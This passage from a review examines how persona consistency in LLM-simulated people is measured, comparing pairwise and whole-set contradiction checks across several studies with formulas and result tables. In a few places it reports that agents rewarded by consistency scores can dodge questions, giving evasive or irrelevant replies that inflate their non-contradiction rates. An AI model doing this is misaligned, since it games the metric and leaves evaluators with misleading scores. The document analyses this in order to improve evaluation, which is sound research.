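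An evaluator needs to include the questions before comparing a persona's answers, because the answer to "When did you leave?" may be only "2019". Including the question turns an answer like "Dogs, cats" into the claim "I like dogs and cats". The check still isn't joint, because the classifier compares that claim with only one other.

Zheng and colleagues also raise a serious objection to worrying about joint contradictions. They acknowledge that a reply may contradict several earlier turns taken together, but write that such cases "rarely occur" in their observations. They inspected 200 conversations with two Chinese chatbots, and each conversation averaged about thirty turns and one contradiction.

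That is probably a fair description of small talk with chatbots of 2022. In one of their examples, a chatbot says it is in Beijing and, in its next reply, that it is in Shanghai. A bot that contradicts itself this early has little chance to make a set of claims that conflict only when taken together. The kind of conversation also matters. Kim and colleagues point out that most persona tests ask questions that are independent or connected only by topic. Few of the answers then constrain each other. People reading for contradictions may also miss the joint ones, since no single earlier line looks wrong.

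### Three scores for simulated people

Abdulhai and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with a judge and defined three scores. Let P be the persona's written profile, r₁ to r_T its replies, and J the judge's verdict (1 for consistent, 0 for inconsistent).

**Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of replies that fit the profile:

(1/T) × the sum of J(P, rₜ) over t = 1, …, T.

**Line-to-line consistency** is the share of replies, from the second onwards, that fit every earlier reply taken singly:

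(1/(T − 1)) × the sum of minᵢ<ₜ J(rᵢ, rₜ) over t = 2, …, T.

**Q&A consistency** uses K questions about the profile. The profile's answer to question k is aₖ, and âₜ,ₖ is the answer inferred from the dialogue up to turn t. The score is the share of answers that match:

(1/(TK)) × the sum of J(aₖ, âₜ,ₖ) over all t and k.

The minimum in the line-to-line formula does the same job as the maximum in Nie and colleagues' pairwise classifier: one bad pair is enough to fail a reply. Suppose an agent tells the bakery story in four replies, starting with its birth year. All six pairs are consistent, so a perfect judge returns 1 for each:

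| New reply | Verdicts against earlier replies | Minimum |
|---|---|---:|
| Thirty at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Worked fifteen years | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Left in 2019 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1, the highest possible, even though nobody could have lived the life these replies describe. A joint version of the formula would replace the minimum with a single check of whether the new reply is consistent with all the earlier ones combined. The last row would then be 0, and the score would be 2/3.

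Prompt-to-line consistency does better if the first three facts are in the profile, because the judge sees the whole profile when it assesses "I left in 2019". If the agent invented the bakery during the conversation, the profile contains nothing for the replies to contradict, so each reply passes.

The software that Abdulhai and colleagues used differs a little from their formula. To save computation, they show the judge the conversation so far and ask which earlier lines clearly conflict with the new one, instead of asking about each pair separately. A judge that worked out the bakery dates might list all three earlier replies, and the last reply would fail. But the instruction is about a conflict with "any line", and no single line conflicts with leaving in 2019, so a judge that follows the instruction literally should return an empty list.

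### What the scores show

The experiments used three small open models as simulated people: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They played students talking to a teacher, patients talking to a therapist, and strangers getting to know each other. The dialogues ran to 10, 20, 40 or 60 turns and came to about 39,000 lines, which a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, judged. These are the mean scores:

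| Role | Model | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Student | Llama | 0.824 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| | Gemma | 0.511 | 0.928 | 0.870 |
| | Mistral | 0.728 | 0.975 | 0.892 |
| Patient | Llama | 0.657 | 0.681 | 0.779 |
| | Gemma | 0.665 | 0.984 | 0.854 |
| | Mistral | 0.863 | 0.964 | 0.810 |
| Stranger | Llama | 0.619 | 0.992 | 0.752 |
| | Gemma | 0.871 | 0.900 | 0.780 |
| | Mistral | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.793 |

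Most of the line-to-line scores are high, but Llama scored only 0.681 as a patient and 0.800 as a student. Abdulhai and colleagues nonetheless describe the scores as uniformly high.

When Llama played a stranger, more than a third of its lines failed the check against its profile, yet almost none conflicted with an earlier line. The two measures can differ this much because an agent can depart from its profile and then stay consistent with what it said instead. One agent was supposed to be Deborah, who has lived in West Virginia all her life, but it began copying its partner's remarks about finding solace in the parks and trails of "the Duluth area" and repeated them for the rest of the excerpt. Three of its five lines failed the prompt-to-line check, but the lines about Duluth agreed with each other.

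Repetition of this kind may also explain why the line-to-line scores of Llama and Mistral rose as dialogues grew longer, while their prompt-to-line scores gradually fell. The rise is surprising because each new reply has more earlier replies to conflict with. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that lines that depart from the profile tend to be consistent with each other, and they conclude that the line-to-line score is less reliable on its own. The judge may also miss more conflicts in longer transcripts, which would raise the score even if the agent had not improved.

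The prompt-to-line score has its own weakness because the judge sometimes treats an omission as a contradiction. Another agent, playing Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin, contradicted his profile by saying he came from the Pacific Northwest. But the judge also failed his story about a cliff rescue, partly because he had "no stated background in search and rescue or climbing". Ethan's profile doesn't mention climbing, so he could be a climber without contradicting it. Rewarding agents for avoiding such verdicts would teach them to say as little as possible beyond their profiles.

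Abdulhai and colleagues used this score as the reward when they trained Llama further. Training raised it by 58.5% for strangers, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. The reward didn't directly encourage agents to keep their invented details compatible with each other, and when Kim and colleagues later interrogated persona agents, fine-tuned models scored lowest.

In the published tables, the judge agreed with human raters about 80% of the time, with an average kappa of about 0.55, though the running text gives 76.73% and 0.400. Agreement was highest of the three measures for line-to-line consistency, at 89.77% to 94.32%, and lowest for Q&A consistency among strangers, at 49.60%. The kappa reported beside that last figure, 0.504, cannot describe the same comparison, because correcting for chance never raises agreement. Abdulhai and colleagues used 75 rating questions in all and did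 not select them for joint contradictions, so high agreement on ordinary lines is very weak evidence of how the judge would handle the bakery story.

### Why the question-and-answer score could see more

Of the three measures, Q&A consistency comes closest to a joint check. Suppose the profile says that the persona left the bakery in 2019, and the agent has mentioned its birth year, its starting age and its fifteen years in the job. Asked when the persona left, someone who knew only the conversation would say about 2025. That answer already combines the agent's three claims, so comparing it with the profile's answer of 2019 is enough to expose the contradiction.

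In practice, the agent answers the questions itself, with access to both its profile and the conversation, so it can copy 2019 from the profile and score 1. The judge also writes all its questions from the profile, so if the agent invented the bakery, none of them will cover it. The score compares each answer with the profile's answer, never with the agent's other answers.

Q&A scores were lower than line-to-line scores in seven of the nine rows, which Abdulhai and colleagues interpret as a sign that surface coherence hides unstable beliefs. That may be part of the reason, but many other things lower a Q&A score. The agent may choose badly among the five options. Some questions ask what the persona would do in a situation, which the profile may not settle. The agent may also contradict a single claim in its profile, which involves only two claims rather than three. A score of 0.752 therefore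 doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers reveal joint contradictions, and we can't tell from the experiment how many do.

### Remembering everything, comparing in pairs

If a judge overlooks old claims in a long transcript, one remedy is to store them separately. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) does this for conversations with AI assistants. After each turn, a language model extracts claims as triples, and a program adds them to a graph whose nodes are people and things and whose links are claims. The program merges names that appear to refer to the same thing and records the turn in which each claim appeared.

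For each node, the program then compares every new claim with every older one. It looks for negations, opposites such as "increases" and "decreases", different numbers attached to similar relations, and different values where only one is possible. The first test that finds a conflict gives the pair a confidence, and the turn's logic score is 1 minus the highest confidence found. In one example, an assistant says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism and, three turns later, that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The negation test gives this pair a confidence of 0.95, so the turn's logic score is 0.05. The program also outputs the two conflicting claims and the test that caught them.

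The program sensibly avoids penalising an assistant for changes the user requests. If a user asks to replace a coffee brand's slogan, the old slogan stays in the graph but is left out of the comparison for that turn. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their own scores may penalise justified changes. For a persona agent, the filter would need to leave out the old birth year when an interviewer says "let's change your birth year to 1975", but still compare against it when the agent changes the year unprompted.

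The program could store all four claims about the bakery in its graph without detecting the contradiction, because it compares one new claim with one old claim at a time and never adds the starting age to the birth year. Personas also pose a more basic problem. The program excludes "I" and other generic words from the nodes it checks, so an evaluator would first have to replace "I" with the persona's name. Shil and Samui leave "higher-order reasoning patterns" to future work.

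The researchers' results are encouraging for contradictions between two claims. On a benchmark of long conversations, the program's session scores correlated at 0.74 with human ratings, compared with 0.61 for a GPT-4o judge that saw the full history. On the researchers' own contradiction tests, the program's mean F1 was 79.8%, compared with 60.4% for the judge. But that test set has only six conversations, each designed around a mechanism that the program handles, so the second comparison favors the program. Cost is a stronger argument for the program, since scoring 1,000 turns cost $0.71, compared with $27.10 for the judge with full history.

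### Other metrics from 2025 and 2026

Several newer metrics compare an agent with an outside description of who it should be. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) includes a judge prompt that rates one reply against a personality profile and the preceding dialogue, focusing on social attitude and wording rather than dates or names. In *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), a judge rates all of a simulated user's turns together against the user's profile on a five-point scale. In *SimAI* (2026), GPT-5 rates simulated patients on five aspects, including background and symptoms. The score is the average of the five ratings, so a patient with a completely wrong background and four perfect ratings would still score 0.8.

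*ARGUS* (2026) applies a stricter rule to simulated customers. To pass, a customer must say "I don't know" instead of inventing a name, address or order number that the scenario doesn't contain. This removes most opportunities for a joint contradiction, provided the scenario itself is consistent. The rule suits a customer returning a parcel much better than a survey respondent, who has to answer questions that no profile covers.

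Other metrics compare the agent with itself. *SPASM* (2026) asks the agent the same question before and during a conversation, turns each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, and defines drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. This compares the two texts, but not necessarily the facts they state. Shil and Samui point out that claims that differ only in a number share most of their wording, which can hide the difference from methods that work on the text as a whole.

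The unit can also be smaller than a reply. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) breaks text into small pieces and measures their accuracy and internal consistency. In one task, it computes both measures separately for each of ten responses and then averages the results, so a conflict between two responses doesn't affect the average.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) compares how an agent describes its personality with how it behaves, by correlating the two across traits. It criticises self-consistency methods for confirming only that surface details such as names, occupations and stated facts stay stable. That criticism is fair if one wants to know how a simulated user will react to something, but a pairwise check doesn't fully confirm even that the stated facts are consistent.

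A few metrics evaluate the whole conversation. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a role-play benchmark that penalises logic errors and breaks in character across entire conversations. The judge in *OSPD* (2026) reads the profile and the full dialogue, and one of its three questions is whether factual claims are consistent across turns. It could therefore catch the contradiction in the bakery story, but the dialogue might still pass. *OSPD* accepts any dialogue that scores at least 70 on all three questions, and a judge might give 75 to a long conversation with one impossible date. The dialogues may also contain few contradictions, because for about 70% of turns the conversation partner is instructed not to probe for specific facts about the character.

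## What happens when a persona agent is questioned at length?

An agent has few chances to contradict itself if nobody asks it for specific facts. Kim and colleagues built PICon, the interview procedure behind the contradiction about Robin's marriage, to ask for as many specific facts as possible. They modeled it, without the coercion, on the methods the Hungarian secret police used to expose false identities, as described in a declassified 1954 CIA report. The police asked logically connected follow-up questions, confronted people with facts obtained elsewhere, and made them tell the same story repeatedly.

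### The interview, step by step

The interviewer, GPT-5, receives the agent's answers but never its profile, so PICon also works on commercial services that keep their characters' instructions secret.

The interview opens with ten questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. They cover topics such as year of birth, children, education, occupation and religion.

GPT-5 then asks forty follow-up questions, basing each one on the conversation so far. It is instructed to assume that the identity is fabricated, get a name from the agent, such as an employer's, and ask five to ten increasingly detailed questions about it: job title, manager, office floor, desk, commute, nearest stop. When a topic is exhausted, it moves to another part of the agent's life, and later it returns to old claims in different words. It is also forbidden to reveal any contradiction it notices.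 For example, if the agent seems to have married someone who was already dead, GPT-5 does not point this out, so the agent isn't prompted to explain that it married twice.

Web checks run alongside these questions. A second model, GPT-5.1, picks out named places, institutions and people from each answer and writes checkable claims about them, such as that Berkeley offers a course called CS 161. GPT-5 searches the web and prompts the agent to confirm that the search result is what it meant.

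Finally, GPT-5 repeats the ten opening questions while the agent still has access to the whole conversation. According to PICon's *Demo*, the advertised number of turns excludes these repeats and the web confirmations, so a fifty-turn interview contains at least sixty questions.

### Why follow-up questions produce collisions

An agent with a written profile can answer unrelated questions by looking up each fact. Its answers will be consistent if the profile is consistent.

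Follow-up questions soon go beyond the profile. Suppose the profile includes only the agent's birth year, 1980, and a past job in a bakery. When an interviewer asks how old the agent was when it started and how long it stayed, it can invent any plausible answers. But those answers, together with the birth year, determine when it left. If the interviewer then asks what year that was, the agent has to work it out, and picking a year that merely sounds right may produce a joint contradiction.

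PICon's interviewer may not ask many such questions, though. Its prompt forbids "date math", which probably means asking the agent to do sums but could also discourage questions about ages and durations. Chained questions also expose plenty of contradictions between two statements. A pairwise check would catch the one in the example Kim and colleagues use to illustrate their method, where an agent says it teaches full-time at Berkeley and, a few questions later, that it is an adjunct working part-time.

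Kim and colleagues didn't interview the same agents with forty unconnected questions, so there is no direct measure of how much the chaining adds.

### How PICon scores the answers

A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the transcript and decides whether each reply is cooperative, meaning that it gives a substantive answer, and whether it contradicts the earlier replies. Let T be the number of turns. Cooperativeness is

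S_coop = (number of cooperative replies) / T.

Before the first cooperative reply, at turn t*, there is nothing to contradict. The non-contradiction rate therefore covers only the turns after it:

S_nc = 1 − (number of contradictory replies after turn t*) / (T − t*).

The internal consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two:

IC = 2 × S_coop × S_nc / (S_coop + S_nc).

Internal consistency includes cooperativeness because an agent that answers every question with "I'd rather not say" never contradicts itself. If an agent gives ten useful answers in fifty turns and never contradicts itself, its non-contradiction rate is 1 but its cooperativeness is 0.2, so its internal consistency is 0.33.

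Retest consistency is the share of the ten opening questions that the agent answers essentially the same way the second time.

### Eighty agents and 63 people

Kim and colleagues tested ten personas from each of eight groups. The Character.ai agents play real public figures. OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM are models further trained to play personas. Abdulhai and colleagues trained Consistent LLM with their own consistency score as the reward. The other five groups all ran on Gemini 3 Flash and rely on instructions or on retrieving stored background. Among these, Twin 2K 500 builds its personas from real people's answers to more than 500 questions, while Nemotron Personas are invented people who match the population statistics of seven countries.

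For comparison, 63 people took the same fifty-turn interview, answering as themselves. They typed their answers into a chat window and were paid $30. Kim and colleagues recruited them through personal referrals rather than a crowdsourcing site to avoid answers written by AI. Most were in their twenties to forties, and Koreans were overrepresented. The interview was in English, so some participants were probably using a second language, which may have lowered their scores slightly.

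These are the mean scores:

| Group | Non-contradiction | Cooperativeness | Internal consistency | Retest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Humans | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Li et al. | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
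| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

No group of agents matched the humans on internal consistency, and all eight groups were less cooperative. More frequent contradictions mostly don't explain the consistency gap, because five of the groups contradicted themselves at a lower rate than the humans did. The judge found about three contradictions per human interview.

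DeepPersona and Character.ai have almost the same combined score for internal consistency, but Character.ai's agents contradicted themselves on a quarter of their turns and DeepPersona's on only one in fifty.

Consistent LLM is the clearest example of an agent that scores badly even though it rarely contradicts itself. Its non-contradiction rate is 0.96, but its score is 0.31 because four fifths of its replies were evasive or had nothing to do with the question. The earlier metrics didn't measure this, so the low score doesn't refute the high scores that Abdulhai and colleagues reported.

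There is an objection to reading the table this way. Evasive replies count as turns without a contradiction, so an agent that dodges most questions gets a flattering rate. A rough correction is to assume that every contradiction came in a cooperative reply and divide by cooperativeness. The humans then contradicted themselves in about 7% of their cooperative replies and Consistent LLM in about 20%, so its 0.96 does flatter it. But DeepPersona, Li et al., Twin 2K 500 and Nemotron come out at 3–5%, still below the humans. (The assumption clearly fails for OpenCharacter, which had far more contradictory replies than cooperative ones. Many of its irrelevant replies must have been contradictory too.)

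Kim and colleagues correctly observe that the two fine-tuned groups scored lowest and that fine-tuning doesn't necessarily produce a consistent persona, but their comparison isn't a fair test of fine-tuning. The instructions in their published code are to run both fine-tuned groups on small Llama models with eight billion parameters, while the prompted groups used the much stronger Gemini 3 Flash. The order of the groups in the middle of the table is also uncertain. When Kim and colleagues drew new samples of ten personas, the Li et al. group averaged 0.83 instead of 0.73, which is higher than any other group's original score.

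Agents score higher on external consistency when they make searchable claims that the web doesn't refute. Character.ai's public figures scored 0.71, the humans scored 0.66, and every other group scored lower.

### Asking the same questions again

The retest should be easy, since the agent can read and copy its earlier answers. Five groups scored between 0.83 and 0.98. The humans lost a few points for replies such as "I already answered that", which the judge counted as inconsistent.

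Character.ai, OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM did much worse. One agent's birth year changed from 1999 to 1944. Some of these failures may again be irrelevant replies rather than changed facts, because the judge only checks whether two answers mean the same thing.

Kim and colleagues also asked each agent the opening questions again in a new session, without the earlier conversation. Consistent LLM matched its original answers 31% of the time and Character.ai 55%. They take this as a sign that the instability comes from the agent rather than the conversation. OpenCharacter fits this explanation less well, because it matched 59% of its answers in a new session but only 14% at the end of the long interview. The conversation seems to have caused most of its inconsistency. Twin 2K 500 matched 95% within the interview but 79% in a new session, presumably because it could no longer copy its earlier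 answers.

Recent models can give very repeatable answers without access to their previous ones. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, ran the same thirty respondents twenty times on each model and found that 23 of 31 models were at least as reliable as people who take a survey twice. However, this result concerns scores on survey scales, and an agent can give the same answers every time even if they cannot all be true together.

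### Staying on one topic

Kim and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the interviewer spent the whole session on the agent's current activity, its field of work or its education. One persona from each group took part. Mean internal consistency fell from 0.69 in the ordinary interview to 0.59, 0.60 and 0.64 on the three topics.

The agents failed in different ways. The Consistent LLM and OpenCharacter personas largely stopped giving useful answers. The Character.ai persona kept answering but contradicted itself more, and its score on education dropped from 0.75 to 0.49. Kim and colleagues think it made up details missing from its profile, then contradicted them when a later question returned to the subject. They give the same explanation for Human Simulacra, although its persona scored higher on two of the three topics than in the ordinary interview.

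A broad profile seems to help. The Nemotron persona scored between 0.88 and 0.96 throughout. The Twin 2K 500 persona scored 0.88 on education but 0.11 on its field of work, which Kim and colleagues attribute to gaps in its profile. Because each group has only one persona, they treat these results as clues rather than a comparison of the groups. Still, if improvisation produces joint contradictions, these transcripts would be a good place to look for them.

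### Are pairwise checks insufficient?

Kim and colleagues conclude that pairwise consistency is "necessary but insufficient" for maintaining a persona. The marriage example proves that it is insufficient, but doesn't show how often contradictions that need three or more statements occur. Kim and colleagues didn't count these contradictions or run a pairwise check on the same transcripts to see what it would have missed. The project's website only repeats that pairwise checks miss such contradictions.

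The count would be fairly easy to get. At the rates in the table, the eighty agents gave at most about 475 contradictory replies in total, nearly three quarters of them from OpenCharacter and Character.ai. A few people could read these in several days and note how many earlier statements each contradiction depends on.

Without that count, the scores give little reason to think that joint contradictions affected the results much. Cooperativeness, which accounts for most of the gap between agents and humans, has nothing to do with contradictions. The retest is a pairwise check, since it compares two answers to the same question, and the two weakest groups stood out very clearly on it. Removing every joint contradiction from the transcripts would probably leave the ranking much the same.

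The paper's second argument for calling pairwise checks "insufficient" is that an agent can avoid contradictions by not answering. The scores support this well. But the remedy is to measure cooperativeness, which an evaluator could do while still checking claims in pairs.

Pairwise consistency is necessary for a set of claims to be true together, because a single contradictory pair makes the whole set impossible. But the judge also found contradictions in interviews with real people, so an evaluator who requires a perfect score holds a persona to a standard that most people don't meet.

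### What the judge was told to look for

The judge may also have missed joint contradictions. Its prompt defines a conflict partly as a reply that is inconsistent with earlier statements because "they cannot all be true at once", which describes a joint check. But the method given in the prompt is to check whether the reply "directly contradicts any previous statement". A judge that followed this literally would compare the reply with each earlier statement separately.

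Two further rules also make the judge less likely to flag a contradiction. It should give explicit statements priority over implied ones, and where a statement has two readings, it should choose the one that avoids a conflict. These rules are sensible ways to prevent false alarms, but a joint contradiction usually depends on something the agent only implied, such as the bakery worker's departure in 2025. The charitable reading of Robin's story is that the speaker married twice. Kim and colleagues list that story as a failure, so the judge presumably flagged it anyway, but it could easily have missed similar ones.

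The check against human annotators doesn't settle this. Five people labelled 200 turns from four transcripts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them more closely than any of the twelve other models did. But the annotators' instructions came from the judge's prompt. If the wording led both the annotators and the model to look for direct contradictions, they would agree and miss the same cases. Kim and colleagues also don't report how many of the 200 turns contained a contradiction of any kind.

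### Impossible answers in simpler settings

Joint contradictions are easier to count when a program can check the answers. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models questions that compare two items, such as which of two historical figures was born first or which of two American cities is further north. They put each question in a separate prompt that didn't include the model's other answers.

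The researchers drew an arrow from the earlier item to the later one for each answer. A circle of arrows, like the circle of siblings, means that the answers cannot all be true. An algorithm then put the items in an order that fits most of the arrows, and the inconsistency score is the number of arrows pointing backwards divided by the number of pairs, which is 190 for twenty items. A better order might exist, so the score is an upper bound. These are some of the results, in per cent:

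| Model | Artworks | Older figures | Recent figures | Cities, east–west | Cities, north–south |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.68 | 9.50 | 1.05 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.21 | 13.68 | 1.07 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| o4-mini | 14.74 | 14.74 | 3.68 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.94 | 25.93 | 27.03 | 82.2 | 25.5 |

A low score can be misleading, because a single unavoidable backward arrow makes the whole set of answers impossible. DeepSeek-R1's score of 1.05% for recent figures corresponds to two backward arrows.

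Not all of these are joint contradictions. Lin and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders, so a model could say both that A came before B and that B came before A. The score doesn't separate these direct clashes from longer circles. If there are no direct clashes, every circle can be reduced to three items. For example, if a circle runs from A to B to C to D and back to A, the model has also compared A with C. If it put C first, then A, B and C form a circle. If it put A first, then A, C and D form one. Interviewers don't ask about every pair, so the smallest conflict in a persona's life story may well involve more than three claims.

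Lin and colleagues also gave the models ten facts about an invented family of eleven and asked how its members were related. The facts determine every answer, so the score in this test is an error rate. It was 1.96% for o4-mini, 9.80% for DeepSeek-R1 and 68.63% for Llama-3-8B. DeepSeek-R1 called the same person one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

### Timelines of whole stories

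*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a persona's life story. The researchers wrote 360 short narratives, mostly personal stories set in Bangladesh, and asked models how every two events in a story relate in time. The model chose from thirteen possible answers, such as "before", "during" and "overlaps", and gave all its answers for a story in one response, including both directions of each pair.

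DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's two answers for the same pair clashed only 0.3% of the time, yet 30 of its 242 complete timelines were impossible. For GPT-6-Luna, 6.4% of pairs clashed and 84 of 222 complete timelines were impossible. The test for impossible timelines appears to use only one answer per pair. If so, each failure involves at least three answers. These results are much better evidence than PICon's that a model can do well on pairs and still give an impossible timeline.

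People make these mistakes too. Of the 360 timelines written as the correct answers, 32 were impossible. In each of the 32, the researchers had marked A as ending exactly when B starts, but both A and B as ending exactly when C starts, which leaves no time for B.

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) reports an even higher failure rate. Five models answered bundles of about five related questions on topics such as scheduling and access rules. They got 74–80% of the questions right, but their answers were consistent with each other and with the given facts in only 46–56% of the bundles. The failures include bundles where a single answer contradicts the facts, so the failure rate overstates how often answers conflict only in combination.

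### How far this carries over to personas

Lin and colleagues and Salla and colleagues report results for questions asked separately, but a persona agent can normally read its earlier answers, which probably makes a large difference. *Time as Structure* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4 answered six questions about each of seven employment tribunal cases, including the filing date, the deadline and the number of days between them. It contradicted itself in four cases when each question had its own prompt and in none when one prompt contained all six. The sample is tiny, and a small Llama model contradicted itself in every scorable case under both arrangements. Still, contradiction rates measured with separate prompts probably overstate how often a capable persona agent contradicts itself.

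Seeing the earlier answers doesn't remove the problem, since the models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested produced impossible timelines within a single response. Those models had a story to read, so a persona agent's task is harder in that it has to make up its own, but easier in that no interviewer asks how every two events in its life relate. How often its story becomes impossible probably depends a good deal on how many dates and durations the interviewer asks for, and PICon's prompt mostly steers the interviewer towards names.

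## Does reading all the claims at once catch more contradictions?

Reading a whole set of claims together gives a judge a chance to catch joint contradictions, but it also changes which other mistakes the judge makes. In the most direct comparison, Song and colleagues (2025) gave models the same sets of statements first as a series of pairs and then all together.

### Two collections of small sets

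One of their datasets, Set-LConVQA, consists of questions and answers about objects in photographs, without the photographs. A consistent set might contain "What colour is the desk?" with the answer "brown", "Is the desk brown?" with "yes", and "Is the desk pink?" with "no". Song and colleagues made inconsistent sets by changing one answer, for example by changing that "no" to "yes". Every inconsistent set therefore contains two answers that directly contradict each other.

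The other dataset, Set-SNLI, starts from the photo captions that Bowman and colleagues collected. A language model wrote the negation of each caption, and logical rules were used to combine captions and negations into sets like the one about the train. Seventeen of the rules produce inconsistent sets. Given what the captions mean, twelve of these rules always produce a set that includes a contradictory pair, in several cases a statement and its own negation. The other five produce joint contradictions. Song and colleagues don't report how many sets came from each rule, so the share of joint contradictions in the test could be well above or below five in seventeen.

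Sets in both datasets average about three and a half statements. Song and colleagues made longer sets by merging up to four into a single list, which averages about fourteen statements.

They scored the results by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding inconsistent sets and one for finding consistent sets. GPT-4o reasoned step by step after seeing five worked examples. The other two models are versions of RoBERTa, which they trained on both datasets:

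| Model | Set-LConVQA, in pairs | Set-LConVQA, together | Set-SNLI, in pairs | Set-SNLI, together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.566 | 0.926 | 0.493 | 0.710 |
| Trained classifier | 0.607 | 0.913 | 0.556 | 0.967 |
| Trained energy model | 0.440 | 0.969 | 0.534 | 0.941 |

### Fewer false alarms

GPT-4o improved most on Set-LConVQA, where every inconsistent set has a contradictory pair. A perfect pairwise check would score 1 on this dataset, but GPT-4o's pairwise check scored 0.566 because it misjudged pairs. Joint contradictions, which appear only when three or more claims are read together, can't explain the improvement.

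Most of GPT-4o's mistakes were probably false alarms, where it called a consistent set inconsistent. The test has about ten inconsistent sets for every four consistent ones, and a check that calls every set inconsistent scores 0.416. A check that caught every inconsistent set but wrongly flagged 84% of the consistent ones would score 0.566, the same as GPT-4o. Other mixtures of errors could produce that score, but Song and colleagues observe that pairwise checks lean heavily towards calling a set inconsistent.

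This happens because one bad verdict on any pair fails the whole set. If a judge wrongly flags a consistent pair with probability e, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among N consistent claims is

1 − (1 − e)^(N(N−1)/2).

With an error rate of 1% per pair, the chance grows quickly:

| Consistent claims | Pairs | Chance of a false alarm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 10 | 10% |
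| 10 | 45 | 36% |
| 20 | 190 | 85% |
| 50 | 1,225 | over 99.99% |

To keep the chance below 5% for fifty claims, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one pair in 24,000. The table is somewhat too pessimistic because real errors aren't independent. A judge that misreads one claim will probably misjudge several of the pairs that contain it, so the errors are concentrated in fewer transcripts.

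A judge that reads the whole set once can raise only one false alarm. If it instead tests each new claim against all the earlier ones, fifty claims require 49 verdicts. At a 1% error rate per verdict, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39%, still far below the near certainty of checking every pair separately. But a verdict on forty claims is harder than a verdict on two, so its error rate may well be higher.

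Song and colleagues also let their trained pairwise models pass a set despite some flagged pairs, and the models scored best when up to roughly 20–40% of the pairs could be flagged. This tolerance could help only because so many of the flags were wrong. They rightly reject the rule as unsound. With that much tolerance, even an accurate checker would pass a list of fourteen statements containing one contradictory pair, since that is only one pair in 91.

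However, some of the alarms may have been correct. Song and colleagues assume that merging consistent sets gives a consistent set, but the captions in Set-SNLI come from different photos. Their instructions to the language model include the negation "There are no people outdoors", which contradicts almost any street scene if both sentences describe the same situation. This problem, which also arose with the boats that sank in two oceans, affects both ways of reading and may partly explain why GPT-4o reached only 0.710 on Set-SNLI with the whole set in view.

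The improvement on Set-SNLI is therefore hard to interpret. GPT-4o probably both caught joint contradictions that pairwise checks cannot find and raised fewer false alarms. Separate scores for the five rules that produce joint contradictions would show how much each contributed to the improvement.

### A small model that scores whole sets

The energy model, SC-Energy, has 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It reads all the statements in shuffled order and outputs one number, the energy, which should be low for a consistent set and high for an inconsistent one. For a consistent set C and an inconsistent set I, the training loss is

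max(0, E(C) − E(I) + α), with α = 0.01.

If C has an energy of 0.30 and I has 0.50, the loss is zero and the model needs no correction. If C has 0.50 and I has 0.45, the loss is 0.06, and training pushes C's energy down relative to I's. Song and colleagues also trained the model on degrees of inconsistency, so that merging two inconsistent sets should give a higher energy than either alone. They then used separate data to choose the energy threshold above which a set counts as inconsistent.

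When the training and test sets came from the same dataset, SC-Energy scored 0.987 on Set-LConVQA and 0.981 on Set-SNLI, well ahead of GPT-4o. But the version trained only on Set-LConVQA scored 0.432 on Set-SNLI, barely better than calling every set inconsistent. The version trained only on Set-SNLI scored 0.508 on Set-LConVQA. An ordinary classifier that read whole sets also scored much lower when tested on the dataset it wasn't trained on.

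These models had learned what contradictions look like in one collection, much as the whole-dialogue classifier in Nie and colleagues' experiment had learned how crowdworkers write. An energy model that compared pairs, also trained only on Set-LConVQA, scored 0.523 on Set-SNLI, compared with 0.432 for whole sets. This is an exception to Song and colleagues' statement that reading whole sets consistently works better.

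A little data from the new collection restored much of the lost performance. With 100 examples from Set-SNLI, the score there rose from 0.432 to 0.666, and with 200 it reached 0.727. In the other direction, 100 examples raised the score from 0.508 to 0.872. A few hundred labelled persona transcripts might therefore be enough to train a useful checker, though life stories vary much more than sets generated from a short list of rules.

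Their least artificial test used contradictions that nobody had planted. GPT-4o answered groups of closely related questions one at a time, such as whether more water on the ground makes the water cycle more intense and whether less water does. Almost half of the groups contained inconsistent answers. When GPT-4o then saw each group together, without worked examples, it recognised 79.6% of the consistent groups but only 39.2% of the inconsistent ones. SC-Energy recognised 81.9% and 54.8%. Any of these contradictions can arise from just two answers, so GPT-4o missed about three in five inconsistent groups even though it was shown both conflicting answers.

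### What the rest of the conversation adds

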